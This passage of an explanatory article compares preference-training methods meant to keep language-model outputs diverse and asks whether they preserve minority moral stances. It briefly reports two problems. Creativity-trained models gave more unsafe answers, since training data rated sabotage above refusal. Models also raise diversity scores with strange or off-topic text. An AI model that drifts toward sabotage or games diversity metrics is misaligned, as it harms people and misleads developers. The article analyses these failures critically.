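6. Train on the pair with the ordinary DPO loss.

When ρ is close to 0, each set contains about one answer, and DivPO becomes ordinary best-against-worst training. At ρ = 0.5, every answer is in one of the two sets. The experiments used values from 0.01 to 0.5.

The developer also needs a way to tell which answers are unusual. The paper tests three:

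- **Model probability.** An answer is unusual if the model gives it a low probability. This costs almost nothing, because the model computes these probabilities anyway.
- **Word frequency.** The algorithm counts how often each word occurs in the set and averages the counts over the words of each answer. A low average means an unusual answer.
- **A model as judge.** Llama 3.1 405B reads the whole set and names the most unique answer. Its instructions tell it to consider unique words, word rarity and phrase structure.

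None of the three looks for the position that an answer takes.

### A pool of six answers

Suppose a model must say in four words whether the nurse from the earlier example should report her colleague's harmless error, and N is 6. The answers, scores and probabilities below are invented.

| | Answer | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Yes, to protect patients." | 0.20 | 30% |
| B | "Yes, to protect everyone." | 0.19 | 12% |
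| C | "Certainly, safeguarding patients matters." | 0.18 | 1% |
| D | "No, to protect colleagues." | 0.16 | 0.5% |
| E | "Yes, rules are rules." | 0.12 | 20% |
| F | "No, mind your business." | 0.10 | 2% |

The scores span 0.10. At ρ = 0.3, the good set contains the answers that score at least 0.17 (A, B and C), and the poor set contains those that score at most 0.13 (E and F). C is the good answer the model is least likely to produce, and E is the poor answer it is most likely to produce, so the model is trained to prefer C to E.

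Word frequency selects the same pair. In the good set, "yes", "to", "protect" and "patients" each occur twice, and the other words occur once. The average word frequency is 2 for A, 1.75 for B and 1.25 for C, so C is again the most unusual. In the poor set, E averages 1.5 because it repeats "rules", while F averages 1.

C and E are both "yes" answers. D, the only "no" with a respectable score, falls between the two sets, so it doesn't affect training.

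At ρ = 0.4, the good set includes answers with scores as low as 0.16, so D now qualifies. Selecting by model probability now picks D, and the model trains to prefer a "no". Selecting by word frequency still picks C, whose average is 1.25. D's average is 2 because it shares "to" and "protect" with A and B. By this measure, a synonym for "protect" is more unusual than the opposite verdict. The judge could select either C or D, though its instructions favour C's rarer vocabulary.

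The cut-off also depends on the worst answer in the pool. If the model had produced a seventh answer, gibberish with a score of 0, the span would double to 0.20. At ρ = 0.3, the good set would then include any answer scoring above 0.14, so D would qualify with the same score as before.

Selecting by model probability picked out the minority verdict here because the answers were short. In longer answers, wording can outweigh stance, as it does in total entropy. A stance that the model takes 1% of the time adds ln 100, or 4.6 nats, to an answer's negative log-probability. If each of 200 tokens varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, wording alone typically moves the total by about 7 nats, so an oddly phrased majority view can easily look more unusual than a plainly phrased minority view.

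### Fictional personas

In the first experiment, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to invent a person and give their first name, city of birth and occupation in JSON, a structured data format. The starting model used the name Astrid in more than 10% of its answers. Answers in a valid format received a reward of 1, and all others received 0. To keep quality from falling, the researchers also added training pairs in which a random valid answer was preferred to a random invalid one.

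Each method had an offline and an online version. In offline training, the starting model generates all the answers in advance. In online training, the current model generates new answers as training proceeds. The main measure was the percentage of unique names, cities and occupations, averaged over the three categories.

| Model | Unique attributes, average |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 24.1% |
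| Online DPO | 8.5% |
| Online DivPO, word frequency | 54.1% |

The paper's abstract reports "45.6% more diverse persona attributes", which is the difference in percentage points between DivPO's 54.1% and DPO's 8.5%. DivPO's figure is more than six times DPO's, whereas a relative increase of 45.6% would have raised 8.5% only to 12.4%. DivPO scores 30 points higher than the starting model.

The measure also depends on how many answers were valid, because an invalid answer supplies no usable name. Only 45.5% of the starting model's answers were valid, far fewer than after training, and a smaller sample usually contains a smaller share of repeated names. For example, a model that picked uniformly at random from 100 names would produce about 63 different names in 100 valid answers (63%), but about 39 in 50 (79%). The comparison between DivPO and DPO is therefore more reliable than the comparison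 of either method with the starting model.

DPO's loss of variety is still real. If the starting model had given only valid answers but otherwise kept its habits, its variety could have fallen from 24.1% to about 11% at worst, still above DPO's 8.5%. Although all valid personas earned the same reward, online DPO narrowed their range, much as ordinary training did with the numbers 1 and 2 in GX-Chen and colleagues' test.

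DPO collapsed more online than offline. This is probably due to feedback like that described by Sinha and colleagues, where training reinforces common answers more often because the model samples them more often. DivPO reverses this feedback, because when a name becomes common, the algorithm chooses another as the preferred example. So online DivPO gave more varied answers than offline DivPO, whose pairs depend on which names were rare before training began. The researchers also found online training more stable in this task, and suspect that offline training saturated quickly because there was only one prompt.

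A more even spread of names, birthplaces and jobs could make a set of characters more realistic, but the task has no attribute for a character's opinions. A nurse from Lagos and a welder from Oslo might give the same answer to every moral question.

### Five words, then a story

In the second experiment, the model received a story title and listed five words that could appear in the story. The researchers sampled 100 answers for each of 5,000 training titles and scored them with the reward model ArmoRM. To test the trained models, they generated 16 lists for each of 1,000 new titles and counted the different words, with a possible maximum of 80 per title.

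| Model | Different words | ArmoRM score | Scored above the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 47.8 | 0.1178 | n/a |
| DPO | 31.1 | 0.1759 | 84% |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.1 | 34.3 | 0.1716 | 84% |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.3 | 54.3 | 0.1645 | 68% |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.5 | 72.1 | 0.1446 | 40% |

All the DivPO rows use model probability to find unusual answers. At ρ = 0.3, DivPO used 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, but its average ArmoRM score was 6.4% lower. It scored higher than the starting model on both measures. GPT-4o and o1-mini, two stronger models from OpenAI, had about the same ArmoRM scores as DPO and used fewer distinct words than it did (29.9 and 27.2).

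The abstract describes the 74.6% as an increase in "story diversity" at similar win rates, but at ρ = 0.3 the win rate against the starting model fell from 84% to 68%. DivPO matched DPO's win rate at ρ = 0.1, where it used only 10% more distinct words. Model probability worked best of the three criteria, increasing diversity over the starting model by up to 35% while still improving quality, compared with 16% for word frequency and 2% for the judge.

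The researchers then gave each list to the original Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which wrote a one-paragraph story around the five words. Each set of 16 stories contained 814 different words with DivPO's lists at ρ = 0.3, 708 with DPO's and 766 with the starting model's own. DivPO's gain over DPO shrank from 75% for the lists to 15% for the stories, and the ArmoRM score was about 2% lower. The DivPO-trained model did not write the stories, so this experiment measures how much of the lists' variety carries over into them.

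Besides counting different words, the researchers measured entropy and how much a standard compression program could shrink the 16 texts, which indicates how repetitive they are. All three measures would detect a switch from "ocean" to "desert", but not whether a story condemns a thief or forgives him.

### Ordinary requests

The paper's fourth version includes a test on general requests. The researchers trained on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and sampled 32 answers to each. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The win rates below are corrected for length because judges tend to favour long answers.

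| Model | Different words in 32 answers | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 1,393 | 23.6% | 2,643 |
| DPO | 995 | 41.3% | 1,915 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.1 | 1,181 | 42.7% | 1,978 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.4 | 1,455 | 42.3% | 2,138 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.5 | 1,910 | 31.3% | 3,878 |

This is the paper's best evidence for DivPO, because the reward model that selected the training pairs did not also judge quality. At ρ = 0.4, DivPO used 46.2% more distinct words than DPO without losing quality. The paper also claims a 2.4% better win rate, but that figure is relative. The absolute difference is one percentage point, which is smaller than the standard error of about 1.5 points.

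DivPO mostly recovered variety that DPO had removed. At ρ = 0.4, its answers contained 4% more distinct words than the starting model's but had slightly lower estimated entropy. They were 12% longer than DPO's, and longer answers have room for more distinct words. At ρ = 0.5, the answers nearly doubled in length and the win rate fell by 11 points.

The effect of ρ also depends on the size of the pool. Raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.4 lowered the ArmoRM score only from 0.181 to 0.176 with 16 samples per prompt, but from 0.180 to 0.144 with 64. The most unusual of 64 answers is usually stranger than the most unusual of 16, so a large pool needs a stricter threshold. A developer who enlarges the pool to catch rare moral views would therefore have to tighten the quality test that those views must pass.

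### ArmoRM as the quality gate

The story and general-request experiments use ArmoRM to determine which answers are good enough to be chosen. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built it on Llama 3 8B in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. For each answer, it predicts 19 kinds of rating taken from eight datasets. These include helpfulness, correctness, coherence, honesty, safety and several aspects of computer code, but none measures originality or moral viewpoint.

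A second network reads the prompt and assigns each rating a weight. A prompt that invites dangerous answers should give safety a large weight, while a mathematics problem should give more to helpfulness. The final score is

R = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) [rᵢ − λᵢ r_verbose]

where x is the prompt, rᵢ is the i-th rating and gᵢ(x) is its weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The term with r_verbose corrects for a preference for long answers, and Wang and colleagues set each λᵢ so that the corrected rating no longer correlates with verbosity.

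All answers to one prompt share the same weights, so two opposed answers about euthanasia get different scores only if their predicted ratings differ. Those predictions reflect the judgement of particular raters. About 200 people in the United States rated one of the datasets, HelpSteer, and GPT-4 rated the largest, UltraFeedback. If these raters found answers on one side of a moral question less helpful or less correct, ArmoRM can learn to give that side lower scores, even without a rating for moral content.

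Weighting the ratings means choosing between values. *Helpful or Safe?* rescored 500 random pairs from UltraFeedback. ArmoRM's default score was higher for the dataset's preferred answer in 74.6% of pairs, but its safety rating alone was higher for that answer in only 45.2%, which is below chance. An answer can therefore be in the good set under one reasonable weighting and in the poor set under another.

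*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested ArmoRM on Moral Stories, a dataset in which a person can pursue an intention by following a social norm or by breaking it. With the norm left out of its input, ArmoRM scored the norm-following action higher in 89.8% of pairs. Most people would want this when the norm forbids theft. But when people disagree about whether to follow a norm, the same tendency would give dissenting answers lower scores before DivPO compared how unusual they were.

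ArmoRM's moral judgements also depend on how the question is worded. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested it and four other reward models on ETHICS, a dataset with separate parts for different moral theories. On the part about utilitarianism, where a model must pick the more pleasant of two situations, all five were close to chance under one standard prompt. When the prompt explicitly asked for a pleasant situation, they were right 69% to 79% of the time on the easier questions. Rewording the prompt could therefore change which answers enter the good set.

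Studies of other reward models give mixed evidence about which views might be disadvantaged. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested six reward models and judges on pairs of answers with opposite values. Given no information about the user, the models tended to prefer secular answers, which attached little importance to God, authority or national pride. They differed on abortion and homosexuality. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven older reward models with American opinion surveys and found the closest match with people from the South and people with less formal education. Demographic groups ranked in a similar order across the seven models (average correlation 0.67), so replacing one model with another might not help the groups whose views were matched least.

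ArmoRM was in neither study, but it may share some leanings with other models built on Llama. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models based on Llama ranked words about authority and fairness higher than models based on Google's Gemma did, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity lower. A developer could therefore change the moral leaning of DivPO's good set by choosing a reward model with a different base.

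Raising ρ would admit more of the views that raters dislike, but it would also admit answers that score low for other reasons, because DivPO does not distinguish a disliked view from a poor argument. In the pool of six, a threshold of 0.4 admits D, which scores 0.16, and would also admit a badly written "yes" with the same score.

### DIVE: the same idea over repeated rounds

*DIVE* applies diverse selection to repeated self-training on mathematics, where a check of the final answer replaces the reward model. The researchers first trained Mistral-7B on worked solutions. In each of six rounds, the current model wrote 10 or 50 solutions to every training question. Solutions with the right final answer went into a correct pool and the others into an incorrect pool. The ordinary procedure draws up to five pairs per question from these pools and trains on them with the DPO loss plus a loss that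 raises the probability of the chosen solutions.

*DIVE* adds three things:

- **An enlarged pool.** The pool keeps the solutions from all earlier rounds. With 10 samples per round, it grows from 10 to 60 over the six rounds.
- **An outlier filter.** A program converts each solution into an embedding, and a method called Isolation Forest removes the ones that lie far from the rest. It divides the points again and again at random. A point that ends up alone after few divisions is an outlier.
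- **Greedy selection.** The algorithm starts with a random solution. At each step it adds the one that makes the selected group most diverse, until it has enough.

DivPO scores each answer separately and keeps the most unusual, whereas greedy selection builds a varied group. Two nearly identical answers could both score well on rarity, but once greedy selection has picked one, the other adds little variety to the group.

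The researchers added the filter because selecting for diversity alone could lower accuracy. They suspected that the algorithm was picking strange, low-quality solutions, which can still reach the correct final answer through faulty reasoning.

The next table gives results with 50 samples per round, from the best of the six rounds. Both diversity columns concern correct solutions.

| Test and method | Variety of word sequences | Distance between embeddings | Right in 1 attempt | Right in any of 50 |
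|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, ordinary | 0.309 | 0.106 | 71.8% | 97.5% |
| GSM8K, DIVE | 0.448 | 0.152 | 72.2% | 97.2% |
| MATH, ordinary | 0.612 | 0.228 | 18.6% | 60.6% |
| MATH, DIVE | 0.692 | 0.273 | 19.4% | 58.6% |

Both kinds of variety rose by more than 40% on GSM8K, and by 13% and 20% on the harder MATH problems. Accuracy hardly changed. The extra variety did not help the model solve more problems within 50 attempts, and on MATH the share it solved fell by two points.

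A larger pool did not help without careful selection. Under the ordinary procedure, taking 50 samples instead of 10 made the correct solutions on GSM8K less varied, with the word-sequence measure falling from 0.345 to 0.309. Diversity lost in early rounds was also hard to recover. The accumulated pool gave more variety from 60 samples per question than a pool of the same size, filled anew by the current model each round, gave from 210. Ordinary training reduced variety among correct solutions by 44% on the easiest problems and by 20% on the hardest.

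On GSM8K, *DIVE* produced more distinct chains of equations, a measure that comes close to variety of reasoning. Two different chains that lead to the same number resemble two moral arguments that lead to the same verdict. The paper limits its claims to mathematics, but a developer could in principle use the same procedure to collect different grounds for reporting the nurse's colleague. It would not collect different verdicts, because the answer check puts every solution with a different conclusion in the incorrect pool.

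### What an outlier filter would do to a rare moral position

Suppose a developer used the outlier filter on 50 answers to a question about assisted dying. Forty-nine recommend some legal access with safeguards, in various words, and one argues that a doctor may never intentionally end a life. If the embedding captures this difference in position, the lone answer lies far from the others and the filter will probably remove it. Otherwise the answer stays in the pool, but greedy selection is not especially likely to pick it.

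A minority view is more likely to pass the filter when several answers express it. Ten answers that oppose assisted dying form a group, so random divisions take longer to isolate each of them. The filter is therefore most likely to remove the rarest positions. A view expressed in 1% of the model's answers would usually appear once in 50 samples or not at all.

Removing outliers makes some sense in mathematics, where most correct solutions to a school problem resemble each other and a very strange one is probably confused. That assumption is less safe for moral arguments, because an unfamiliar answer may be incoherent or may come from a tradition that the training data barely covers. Distance from the majority doesn't distinguish the two. A developer could replace the filter with a person or model that checks whether each unusual argument is coherent, but the check would need to avoid ArmoRM's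 problem of treating an unpopular view as a poor answer.

The enlarged pool would be more useful for moral questions because it keeps old answers. If the model argued against assisted dying in the first round and never again, the pool would still contain that argument in the sixth round.

### The sampling limit

Like MARA, DivPO and *DIVE* can only work with answers that the model has produced. If a model takes a stance with probability p and the samples are independent, the stance appears at least once in N samples with probability

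1 − (1 − p)^N

| How often the model takes the stance | 8 samples | 32 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57.0% | 96.6% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 27.5% | 63.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 9.5% |

DivPO used 100 samples per prompt for the story words and 32 for general requests. With 32 samples, a stance that appears in 1% of the model's answers would be missing from almost three-quarters of the pools. A developer would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

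Answers that take the stance must also pass the quality gate. If the reward model admits half of them, the effective rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the probability that at least one reaches the good set is 15% with 32 samples and 39% with 100.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) proves that DPO gives the model no signal to move towards a high-quality answer that lies outside the answers covered by the comparison data. The model might still learn to give such answers from other prompts. If each of 10,000 prompts had a minority stance that appeared in 1% of answers, about 2,750 of the 32-answer pools would contain one, and training on those could make the model more likely to defend minority positions on the remaining prompts. No experiment on DivPO tests this for moral questions.

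When a rare stance does appear, selection can greatly amplify it. Suppose the criterion recognised stances perfectly and every answer passed the quality threshold. With 100 samples per prompt, a stance that makes up 1% of the model's answers would supply the preferred example for 63% of prompts. DivPO has no target share at which it stops amplifying a stance. In online training, a stance loses its advantage once it is no longer the rarest, which pushes the stances that pass the threshold towards equal frequency, regardless of how many people hold them. In offline training, the choice of examples doesn't adjust as the model changes.

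For the same reason, a developer would do better to select for diversity early. In the earlier 80/20 example, ordinary DPO with β = 0.1 reduced a view held by 20% of raters to about one answer in a million. After that, even a pool of 100 answers would contain the view for only about one prompt in 10,000.

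## Giving rare good stories more weight in creative writing

DivPO trains on one chosen and one rejected answer from each pool and discards the rest. A developer with a fixed collection of human-written stories may not want to discard so many. In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) keep nearly all the stories and give a pair more weight in training when its preferred story is unlike the others written for the same prompt.

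### Deviation as a weight

Chung and colleagues define a story's deviation as its average distance from all the other stories for the same prompt. They measure this as the cosine distance between the stories' embeddings, which is zero when two embeddings point in the same direction.

To turn deviations into weights, they first rescale them within each prompt so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. They then multiply all of them by a constant that makes the weights add up to the number of stories. The weight δ_w of the preferred story multiplies the DPO loss:

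−δ_w ln σ( β ln[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β ln[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] )

The deviation of the rejected story plays no part. Chung and colleagues call this diversified DPO, or DDPO.

They make the same change to odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which needs no reference model. ORPO uses the odds of a story, π(y)/(1 − π(y)), and minimises

−ln π(y_w) − λ ln σ( ln[odds(y_w)/odds(y_l)] )

The first term trains the model to imitate the preferred story, and the second trains it to favour that story over the rejected one. The diversified version, DORPO, multiplies both terms by δ_w.

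### Four stories and one pair

Suppose a prompt has four stories with the following average distances, which are invented.

| Story | Average distance from the others | Rescaled | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.4 | 1 |
| D | 0.50 | 1 | 2.5 |

When training starts, the policy equals the reference model, so the ordinary DPO loss for any pair is ln 2, or 0.69. If readers preferred D to B, DDPO raises the loss to 1.73, and the model learns from the pair 2.5 times as strongly. If they preferred B to D, the loss is 0.35. If they preferred A to any other story, the loss is zero, so the model learns nothing from that preference.

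The weights also change where training would end. Suppose many readers compare B with D, and a share p of them prefers D. If m stands for the expression inside σ when D is the preferred story, the average loss is

−p δ_D ln σ(m) − (1 − p) δ_B ln σ(−m)

which is smallest when

exp(m) = [p/(1 − p)] × [δ_D/δ_B]

The ratio of the weights therefore multiplies the readers' odds, and the result is then raised to the power 1/β, as in ordinary DPO. If only 20% of readers prefer D and the reference model is neutral, ordinary DPO at β = 0.1 favours B by about a million to one. In the table, D has five times the weight of B, which outweighs the readers' 4 to 1 preference for B, so the ideal policy favours D by (5/4)^10, or about 9 to 1.

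Real training would move the model much less, because Chung and colleagues tried to use each story in only one pair and trained for three passes through the data. But the calculation shows that DDPO can exaggerate a minority preference as easily as DPO exaggerates a majority one, because its objective is not to reproduce the division among readers.

### Stories from Reddit

The training data came from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post prompts and others reply with stories. The dataset contained 421,330 stories for 95,805 prompts, and the stories averaged about 500 words. Chung and colleagues treated readers' upvotes as a sign of quality and, where possible, paired stories at least five upvotes apart. Upvotes also reflect how many people saw a story. The median number of upvotes was 2, and the maximum was 23,079.

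At least half of the prompts had only two stories. Two stories are equally far from each other, so each gets a weight of 1, and DDPO becomes ordinary DPO for these prompts. They account for at least 23% of the stories in the training set.

The researchers measured distance in meaning with a general embedding model, jina-embeddings-v3, and distance in style with a model trained to recognise whether the same person wrote two texts. Their combined version multiplies the square roots of the two rescaled deviations, so a story that scores zero on either gets a weight of zero. A story with the most typical style for its prompt would therefore never count as a preferred example, however unusual its plot or moral.

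The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B and generated four stories for each of 1,000 new prompts. A separate reward model, trained to predict upvotes, scored quality; its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the real votes. The combined version of DDPO on Llama came close to human writers in semantic variety and was slightly below them in stylistic variety. It scored slightly lower on quality than GPT-4o did when GPT-4o was asked to avoid its earlier stories. GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 wrote high-scoring but much less varied stories.

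Part of this variety came from the data, since models trained on the same stories with ordinary DPO also produced more varied writing than GPT-4o. DDPO also had an advantage on the embedding-based measures, because they used the same embedding models that set its training weights.

The human evaluation is a more independent check. Five of the paper's authors compared sets of four stories for 50 prompts without knowing which model had written which stories. They read 100-word summaries written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The remaining judgements in each comparison were undecided.

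| Comparison | Contains the best story | More varied set |
|---|---|---|
| DDPO against GPT-4o | 68% to 24% | 100% to 0% |
| DDPO against DPO | 50% to 34% | 62% to 26% |

DDPO and DPO differed significantly in variety but not in quality, in the statistical sense. The judges hardly agreed about variety, however. Their agreement was 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.95 when they judged variety against GPT-4o. The summaries also removed style and probably much of the narrator's attitude to the characters.

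Given the prompt "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now," GPT-4o wrote four stories about a new leader's fear or self-doubt. DDPO produced stories about a president who cannot take a life, a couple with dark secrets sheltering from a storm, a child whose family hunts sea spirits, and a young bear prince facing an arranged marriage. The president's story raises a moral question that GPT-4o's stories do not. But the stories about the couple and the child have little obvious connection with the prompt, and a model can increase its distance scores just by writing off-topic stories.

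When Chung and colleagues limited the data to at most four stories per prompt, DDPO's quality fell. They suspected that too many preferred stories had a weight of zero. Raising the minimum weight to 0.1 restored quality to DPO's level but lost some semantic variety. Using better preferred stories also helped. With more stories per prompt, DDPO gave more variety than DPO or DivPO at similar quality, although DivPO often scored slightly higher on quality.

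The comparison put DivPO at a disadvantage, because many Reddit prompts had too few stories to filter. If the target was six stories and a prompt had only four, the researchers kept all four.

### Four signals in one objective

An answer can be unlike the others without being original or good. Psychologists usually require a creative product to be new, surprising and valuable. Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, therefore replace the single weight with a sum:

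λ_d × diversity + λ_n × novelty + λ_s × surprise + λ_q × quality

This sum multiplies the DPO loss. All four scores describe the preferred answer and run from 0 to 1, and the developer chooses the λ values. Setting λ_d to 1 and the others to 0 gives a version of DDPO. The researchers calculate the scores as follows:

- **Diversity** is the average embedding distance between the answer and the other preferred answers to the same prompt.
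- **Novelty** starts with the average distance in meaning between the words inside the answer. The score is the gap between this figure and the same figure for all the preferred answers to the prompt.
- **Surprise** depends on how improbable another language model, Gemma-2-27B, finds the answer.
- **Quality** is the score from an existing reward model.

The novelty score doesn't depend on the direction of the gap, so an answer whose words are unusually close in meaning can score as high as one whose words are unusually far apart.

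The training data came from MuCE, a collection of more than 200,000 human answers to psychological tests of creativity. At least two people rated each answer. Ismayilzada and colleagues trained on 42,058 English pairs from 13 tasks, such as finding new uses for objects and writing short stories. They kept only answers that all raters agreed on, and acknowledge that this may hide genuine disagreement.

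They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. A model trained with one signal generally did best on the matching measure, with little loss of quality. Adding the quality signal raised quality but reduced the gain on the other measure. Ordinary DPO on the same data did better than GPT-4o and two other commercial models, so much of the improvement came from the human answers.

In a blind test, 15 people made 320 comparisons between endings for unfinished sentences. The version trained for novelty, diversity and surprise, without the extra quality signal, beat every baseline, including GPT-4o. The test used the four answers from each model that scored highest on the automatic measures, so it compared the models' best work rather than their typical work. On NoveltyBench, an outside benchmark, the new models gave more distinct answers than the baselines, but a model trained only to imitate good MuCE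 answers, without preference training, scored higher on quality.

A response can score highly just for being strange. For example, when asked to complete "At a sleepover we ...", the model trained for surprise wrote, "Operate on each other to implant a permanent adrenaline gland."

The data also include moral choices. One task, Malevolent Problems, asks for ways to take revenge on people or sabotage them, and supplied 424 of the training pairs. In an example from MuCE, a student plans to hand in a classmate's ideas and must deal with the risk that the classmate will submit them too. Raters, who were judging creativity, gave a low score to "I will not do the above" and a high score to ruining the classmate's notebook with water. A pair like this would train a model to prefer sabotage to refusal.

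Ismayilzada and colleagues noticed that their models were more likely to give unsafe or toxic answers, even to prompts that did not ask for them. They did not measure the size of this change or separate the effect of the data from that of the new weighting. None of their four signals would detect the shift toward unsafe answers. A model that started suggesting sabotage instead of refusing would score higher on creativity, although its moral views might be no more varied.

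### Short answers that look diverse

Shortening a text can also raise its diversity score. The type-token ratio, for example, is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. If a 50-word story uses 40 different words, its ratio is 0.80. Adding 50 more words, 25 of them new, lowers the ratio to 0.65, because words such as "the" and "she" repeat. Cutting those added words would bring the ratio back to 0.80, even if they contained the story's best idea.

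Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) found in *Diverse, not Short* that shorter texts tend to score higher on both entropy, their measure of how unpredictable a story's wording is, and ArmoRM, the reward model in DivPO's story experiments. When they applied DivPO's selection to their own stories using these two measures, the chosen stories were on average 50 words shorter than the rejected ones.

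Other measures favour long answers, including the count of different words in the DivPO experiments. Longer stories also tend to score higher on divergent semantic integration (DSI), the average distance in meaning between the words of a text. A developer's choice of measure can therefore push a model towards shorter or longer answers, whether or not the ideas in them become more varied.

Deshpande and colleagues remove length from the selection of pairs. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo-2 7B to write stories of about five sentences containing three given words. They then told each model that they disliked its story and asked for another of the same length, with a different plot, different characters and a different opening. This produced 200,000 pairs per model. They kept a pair only if the second story met four conditions:

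- Its ArmoRM score was at least the median for first stories.
- Its ArmoRM score was higher than the first story's.
- Its entropy was higher than the first story's.
- Its length was within five words of the first story's.

From the remaining pairs, they chose the 3,000 with the largest gain in entropy and trained the model on them with ordinary DPO, with the second story as the preferred one. A version that takes less compute replaces entropy with the type-token ratio and ArmoRM with another word statistic. It worked almost as well, although each substitute had a correlation of less than 0.25 with the measure it replaced.

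They tested the models on four tasks: listing ten unrelated words, inventing personas, finding new uses for objects, and writing stories. The table gives the results for Llama. Each percentage is the share of distinct items across all the answers.

| Task and measure | Before training | DivPO | Diverse, not Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated words, different words | 45.8% | 45.9% | 49.1% |
| Personas, different names | 65% | 61% | 69% |
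| Personas, different cities | 33% | 31% | 42% |
| Personas, different occupations | 41% | 39% | 49% |
| New uses, distance from the object | 0.8876 | 0.8837 | 0.8878 |
| Stories, DSI | 0.8515 | 0.8521 | 0.8581 |
| Stories, ArmoRM score | 0.1451 | 0.1495 | 0.1405 |
| Stories, average length in words | 123 | 111 | 139 |

The clearest gains are in personas, which did not appear in the training data. DivPO slightly lowered the variety of Llama's personas in these tests, though it raised variety greatly in the original DivPO experiments, which trained models directly on that task. The gains from *Diverse, not Short* did not extend to every model. On Olmo-2 7B, the share of different cities fell from 31% to 27%. On Olmo-2 13B, which learned from the 7B model's stories, the share of different words in the lists fell from 34% to 33%, though most other measures rose slightly.

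The story results are harder to interpret because DSI favours long stories and Llama's stories became 13% longer, so some of the increase in DSI may come from length. The training pairs were matched for length, but many of the selected pairs were long, which may be why the stories grew. Deshpande and colleagues corrected for length by ranking each story against others with the same number of words. After this correction, Olmo-2 7B still gained on most measures of vocabulary and did better than DivPO, but its ArmoRM score fell slightly.

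Entropy, the type-token ratio and DSI each measure one story at a time, so a model that wrote the same richly worded story for every prompt could score well on all three. In this method, differences between stories come from the request for a new plot and new characters, which does not mention the story's moral.

### Plot against moral

Three invented stories show how these measures would treat a difference in moral outlook.

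- **Mara at peace:** "Mara copied the safety reports and gave them to a newspaper. The factory closed, and her neighbours lost their jobs. Walking past the dark building, she knew she had done right."
- **Mara ashamed:** The same story, with "wrong" as its last word.
- **Jonas at peace:** "On a mining moon, Jonas told inspectors about the leaking dome. The colony shut, and every miner went home poor. Watching the last shuttle leave, he had no regrets."

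The story in which Mara is at peace and the one in which Jonas is at peace have different plots but the same moral, that exposing a danger is right even if other people lose their livelihoods. The two stories about Mara share a plot but have opposing morals.

| Measure | What it is computed on | Different plots, same moral | Same plot, opposed morals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of different words | Both stories together | 50 | 28 |
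| Semantic deviation | Embeddings of whole stories | Large distance | Probably a small distance |
| Style deviation | Embeddings of writing style | Small distance | Almost no distance |
| Novelty | Word meanings within each story | Scores may differ | Nearly equal scores |
| Type-token ratio | Words within each story | 0.87 and 0.93 | 0.87 and 0.87 |

The first two measures would count the different plots as diverse, but probably not the opposed morals. Surprise is the signal most likely to respond to Mara's shame, but only weakly. If Gemma gave "right" a probability of 50% and "wrong" 10%, using "wrong" instead of "right" would make the whole story five times less likely. Averaged over the story's 31 words, surprise would rise by about 5%. A strange name could raise it more.

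Tests of embedding models support the estimate for semantic deviation. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested how well such models find arguments for or against a claim. Without further training, 39.7% of the best model's results on one dataset were on the right topic but took the wrong side. Training on pairs of opposed arguments cut this to 2%, so embeddings can represent stance if developers train them to. But on another dataset, the share of results with the right stance and the wrong topic rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. The study did not include jina-embeddings-v3, and it used arguments instead of stories.

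*SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues, 2026) tested embeddings on plot summaries. People decided which of two stories was more like a third, considering theme, events and outcome. Three embedding models agreed with them in 58.5% to 66.75% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. The cases were hard, chosen because two language models had disagreed about them. The outcome includes any moral lesson, according to *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), by one of the competing teams. The judges said theme contributed to 99% of their decisions and outcome to only 42%, so people too might call the two Mara stories alike.

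A contradiction classifier like the one Karouzos and colleagues used would detect a contradiction between a story in which Mara did right and one in which she did wrong. By that measure, Olmo 3's stories stayed logically distinct after training. But stories can also contradict each other in plot, such as when a king dies in one and lives in the other.

Other features of stories can become less varied unnoticed in the same way. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a paper at the ICML conference, found that emotional arcs and types of opening became less varied even under training designed to preserve diversity. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model with human authors and found that sentences expressing conflict became rarer and neutral ones more common after preference training. They criticise DivPO and DDPO for not specifying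 which properties of a story are worth preserving.

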